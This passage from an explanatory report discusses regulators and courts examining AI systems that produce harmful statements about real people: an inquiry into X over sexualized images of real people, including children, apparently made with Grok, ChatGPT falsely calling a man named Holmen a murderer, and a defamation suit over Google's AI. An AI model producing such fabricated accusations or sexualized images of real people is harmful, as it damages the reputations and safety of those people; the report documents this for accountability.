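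Regulators have begun to examine cases where these limits are missing or fail. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X over sexualized images of real people, including children, that users had apparently made with its AI model, Grok.

### What outsiders can verify

If ChatGPT stops calling Holmen a murderer, the cause could be a filter, a web search, a newer model or an edit to the model's weights. An outsider can look for clues by turning off web search or by comparing ChatGPT's answers with the API's, as journalists did with the blocked names. But only someone with access to the weights from before and after a change could confirm that OpenAI had edited them.

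Even the Canadian regulators relied heavily on OpenAI's written statements and interviews with its employees. They did not get enough evidence to judge whether OpenAI's process for public figures works. OpenAI's accuracy tests for GPT-5 include writing short biographies of notable people, but these are little help in finding errors about someone as obscure as Holmen.

Lawsuits may reveal more about how companies correct or suppress what their AI systems say about people. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a court refused Google's request to dismiss a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. If the case continues, Google may have to disclose what it did to stop its AI's false statements about him. The ruling does not mean that Google is liable for those statements.
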